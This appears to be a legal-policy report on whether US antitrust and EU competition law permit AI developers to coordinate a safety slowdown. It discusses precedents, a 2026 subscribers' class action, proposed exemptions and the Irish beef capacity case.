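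The Court left some room for rules that make competition work better, such as a profession's ban on deceptive bids. AI developers could similarly defend a common safety test as a way to help customers compare models. An agreement to slow down is much closer to the engineers' ban on bidding, because its supporters say competition makes developers careless.

In 1983, a group of lawyers in Washington, D.C., who represented defendants who couldn't afford a lawyer, agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would give poor defendants better representation. The Supreme Court ruled in 1990 that the boycott was illegal per se, despite its good cause.

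Courts have reason to be suspicious, because companies sometimes use safety to keep out competitors. In 1980, makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed the annual meeting of an American fire-safety association with new members, who narrowly defeated a proposal to approve plastic conduit. A manufacturer of plastic conduit sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat the vote as protected lobbying.

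### What may rivals do together?

Much joint safety work is probably legal already. Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, lists sharing information about software vulnerabilities, malicious uses, incidents and defensive techniques as examples. Officials also seem comfortable with joint testing. Companies take a greater legal risk if they discuss their models' capabilities, when they will release them, how much they invest in training or how fast they should develop AI.

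The nearest precedent is a 2014 statement in which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law. Companies could share information such as the signs of an attack, but not their prices, costs, customers or strategic plans. In 2015 Congress exempted this kind of sharing from antitrust law. Neither measure would cover an agreement about the speed of research.

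The law that encourages joint research ventures gives them only partial protection from antitrust liability, according to Holland & Knight. Courts judge these ventures by the rule of reason, and a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses from a registered venture, not triple that amount. But the law generally doesn't protect an agreement that limits the members' other research, which a pacing agreement would do.

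Companies can also ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance and say whether it would sue. The answer doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state governments. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and opened an inquiry in 2026 into what guidance companies need. Until they publish new guidance, developers planning joint safety work have less to rely on.

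Developers may legally lobby together for a law that would slow them all down. In the leading case, from 1961, railways had campaigned jointly for laws to hold back truckers. The Supreme Court held that the Sherman Act didn't apply, even though the railways wanted to hurt their competitors.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on September 18, 2026. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the country. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this makes subscriptions less valuable.

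The plaintiffs say the agreement took shape mostly on September 12, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis each responded favourably in public. They also point to the July letter, in which employees wrote of "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The plaintiffs object to "collective restraint", which they call a shortcut that replaces each company's own accountability. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

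Proving an agreement may be difficult. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional phone companies of agreeing to stay out of each other's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because each company had its own reasons to stay in its own territory and the customers alleged too few facts to suggest an agreement. AI developers also had their own reasons to slow down after the Hugging Face attack. The September replies set no common limit, and Musk said research was unlikely to slow.

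However, companies can face legal action even for proposals they make in public. In 2004 the chief executive of Valassis, which printed coupon inserts for newspapers, used a call with investors to describe how it and its only rival could end a price war. The FTC accused Valassis of inviting its rival to collude, and the company settled in 2006. Amodei also published a proposal to his competitors, but he asked the government to mediate and proposed limits on research instead of prices.

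Subscribers would also have to show what they lost in a year when prices fell and new models kept appearing. Suppose 30 million of them pay $20 a month, and a court decides that slower progress made three months of service worth 5% less. Each subscriber would have lost $3, for a total of $90 million, which antitrust law would triple to $270 million. Anthropic spent that much on compute every two or three days in the third quarter of 2026. A court order against further coordination would matter more to the developers than the damages.

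The case has so far been about procedure, and no court appears to have decided whether the companies agreed to anything. *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other defendants and send the claims against it to arbitration. By November 16 the judge had refused to let it separate, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

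Four days before that report, a group of nonprofits had sued the same four companies and Meta in a California state court, asking it to freeze the development of advanced AI, according to Atkins (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*. A developer would reduce its risk in both lawsuits by slowing down alone, but doing so by agreement would help the subscribers' case.

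### Should developers get an exemption?

Amodei wrote that the government should "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman said developers didn't need to wait for one. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. A waiver for conversations would probably protect talks that are mostly legal already. Only the broader exemption would protect an agreement to limit research.

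Some senators had already got a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill before Amodei's essay appeared, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Members of Congress were still negotiating other parts of the bill at the start of December.

Antitrust officials from both parties were sceptical of an exemption, for different reasons.

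- **Andrew Ferguson**, who chairs the FTC under Trump, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". He fears that the leading developers want protection from new competitors.
- **Stanley Woodward**, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for safety work. He offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern and pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement. His department was reportedly considering new guidance.
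- **Lina Khan**, a former FTC chair, said existing laws already deal with dangerous or defective products, and that AI has no exemption from them.
- **Jonathan Kanter**, who used to run the antitrust division, said companies don't have to coordinate to make safe products, and that the law doesn't forbid genuine collaboration on safety.

Khan and Kanter's argument is most convincing for harm that a developer causes by itself and could pay for. A company that sells a faulty model, for example, can fix it without consulting anyone. The argument is less convincing if the danger comes from the race, because a developer that slows down alone may lose customers without making the industry much safer. A large enough disaster would also cost more than any company could pay, so the threat of lawsuits would not make developers careful enough.

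Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but thought guidance would help. The Chamber is a business lobby, so their reluctance is more notable. One said the major developers had shown that they lacked the right incentives, so the government should regulate frontier models directly. Another said the engineers' case arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against competition. If so, agency guidance could make the agencies less likely to sue over a pacing agreement, but it couldn't make the agreement legal.

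The US government has let competitors coordinate in an emergency before. In 2020 it used the Defense Production Act to let suppliers of masks and other medical equipment share information and plan deliveries under official supervision. Companies that followed the approved plan had a defence against antitrust suits. A similar arrangement for AI could let officials attend the meetings, approve each limit and set an end date. This would partly address Ferguson's worry about moats, though small developers might still have no say in the limits.

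### Cutting capacity in Europe

An American antitrust exemption wouldn't protect developers under European Union law, which applies to agreements that affect competition in Europe wherever the companies are based. The closest case on a joint cutback involved the Irish beef industry.

By the late 1990s Ireland's beef processors had far more slaughtering capacity than they needed. A study for the government and the industry recommended closing plants, and in 2002 the ten main processors agreed to cut the industry's capacity by about a quarter. The processors that stayed would pay the others to leave. Those leaving promised not to compete in Ireland for two years and not to let their sites be used for beef processing for five.

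Those who stayed would fund the plan with a levy of €2 on each animal up to their usual volume and €11 on each animal above it. A processor that normally slaughtered 50,000 cattle a year and increased this to 60,000 would pay €210,000, including €110,000 for the extra 10,000. The levy therefore also discouraged those who stayed from expanding, although the processors said they only wanted to remove waste.

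In 2008 the European Court of Justice held that the object of the agreement was to restrict competition, so the Irish authority didn't have to prove that the agreement had raised prices. The processors' good intentions and the industry's crisis didn't change this. They could only seek an exception, which requires an agreement to bring economic benefits, give consumers a fair share of them, restrict competition no more than necessary and leave real competition in place. The case went back to the Irish courts, and the processors gave up in 2011.

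A cap on AI research would probably fare no better at the first stage, particularly since the European Commission has already fined carmakers for agreeing to hold back clean technology. The exception may leave slightly more room for a safety argument than American law does. In its 2023 guidelines on sustainability agreements, the Commission accepts some benefits to society at large if the people who benefit are largely the same as the customers who pay. All chatbot subscribers would benefit from avoiding a disaster, but developers would still need evidence that the slowdown reduced the risk and that a milder agreement wouldn't have been enough.

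### Agreement, exemption or law

An exemption makes an agreement legal but doesn't force anyone to join. Governments tolerated the shipping conferences for decades, and the members still had to fight off newcomers. A binding rule could cover every developer that trains or sells models in the country, as oil quotas covered every well once the state enforced them.

| | Who has to comply? | Is it legal under US antitrust law? | Who punishes a developer that speeds up? |
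|---|---|---|---|
| Private agreement | Members | Probably not, if it limits research | The other members, by racing |
| Exempted agreement | Members | Yes, within the terms of the exemption | The other members, or a court if the contract allows it |
| Binding public rule | All developers within the government's reach | Yes | The government |

A public rule has its own problems. Officials have to define which models it covers and keep the definition current, and large developers will lobby over that definition. An American rule also does not bind laboratories in China.

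None of the leading American measures limits the pace of research either. An executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly doesn't authorize compulsory licensing, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July, would go further by requiring developers of frontier models to publish information about those models, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and let independent organizations review their work, as Saxena explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

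After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, was reworking it. Lau and colleagues report that the new version would add audits and disclosure when developers use AI to help build new models, and would let states keep stricter laws.

Such a law could still make a slowdown easier. If every developer had to report how much compute it used for research, and independent auditors checked the figures, each could see whether its rivals were slowing down and adjust its own pace. American law allows companies to react to what their competitors do in public, so they wouldn't need an agreement that a court could strike down. Developers could also see from the same reports when their rivals were speeding up.
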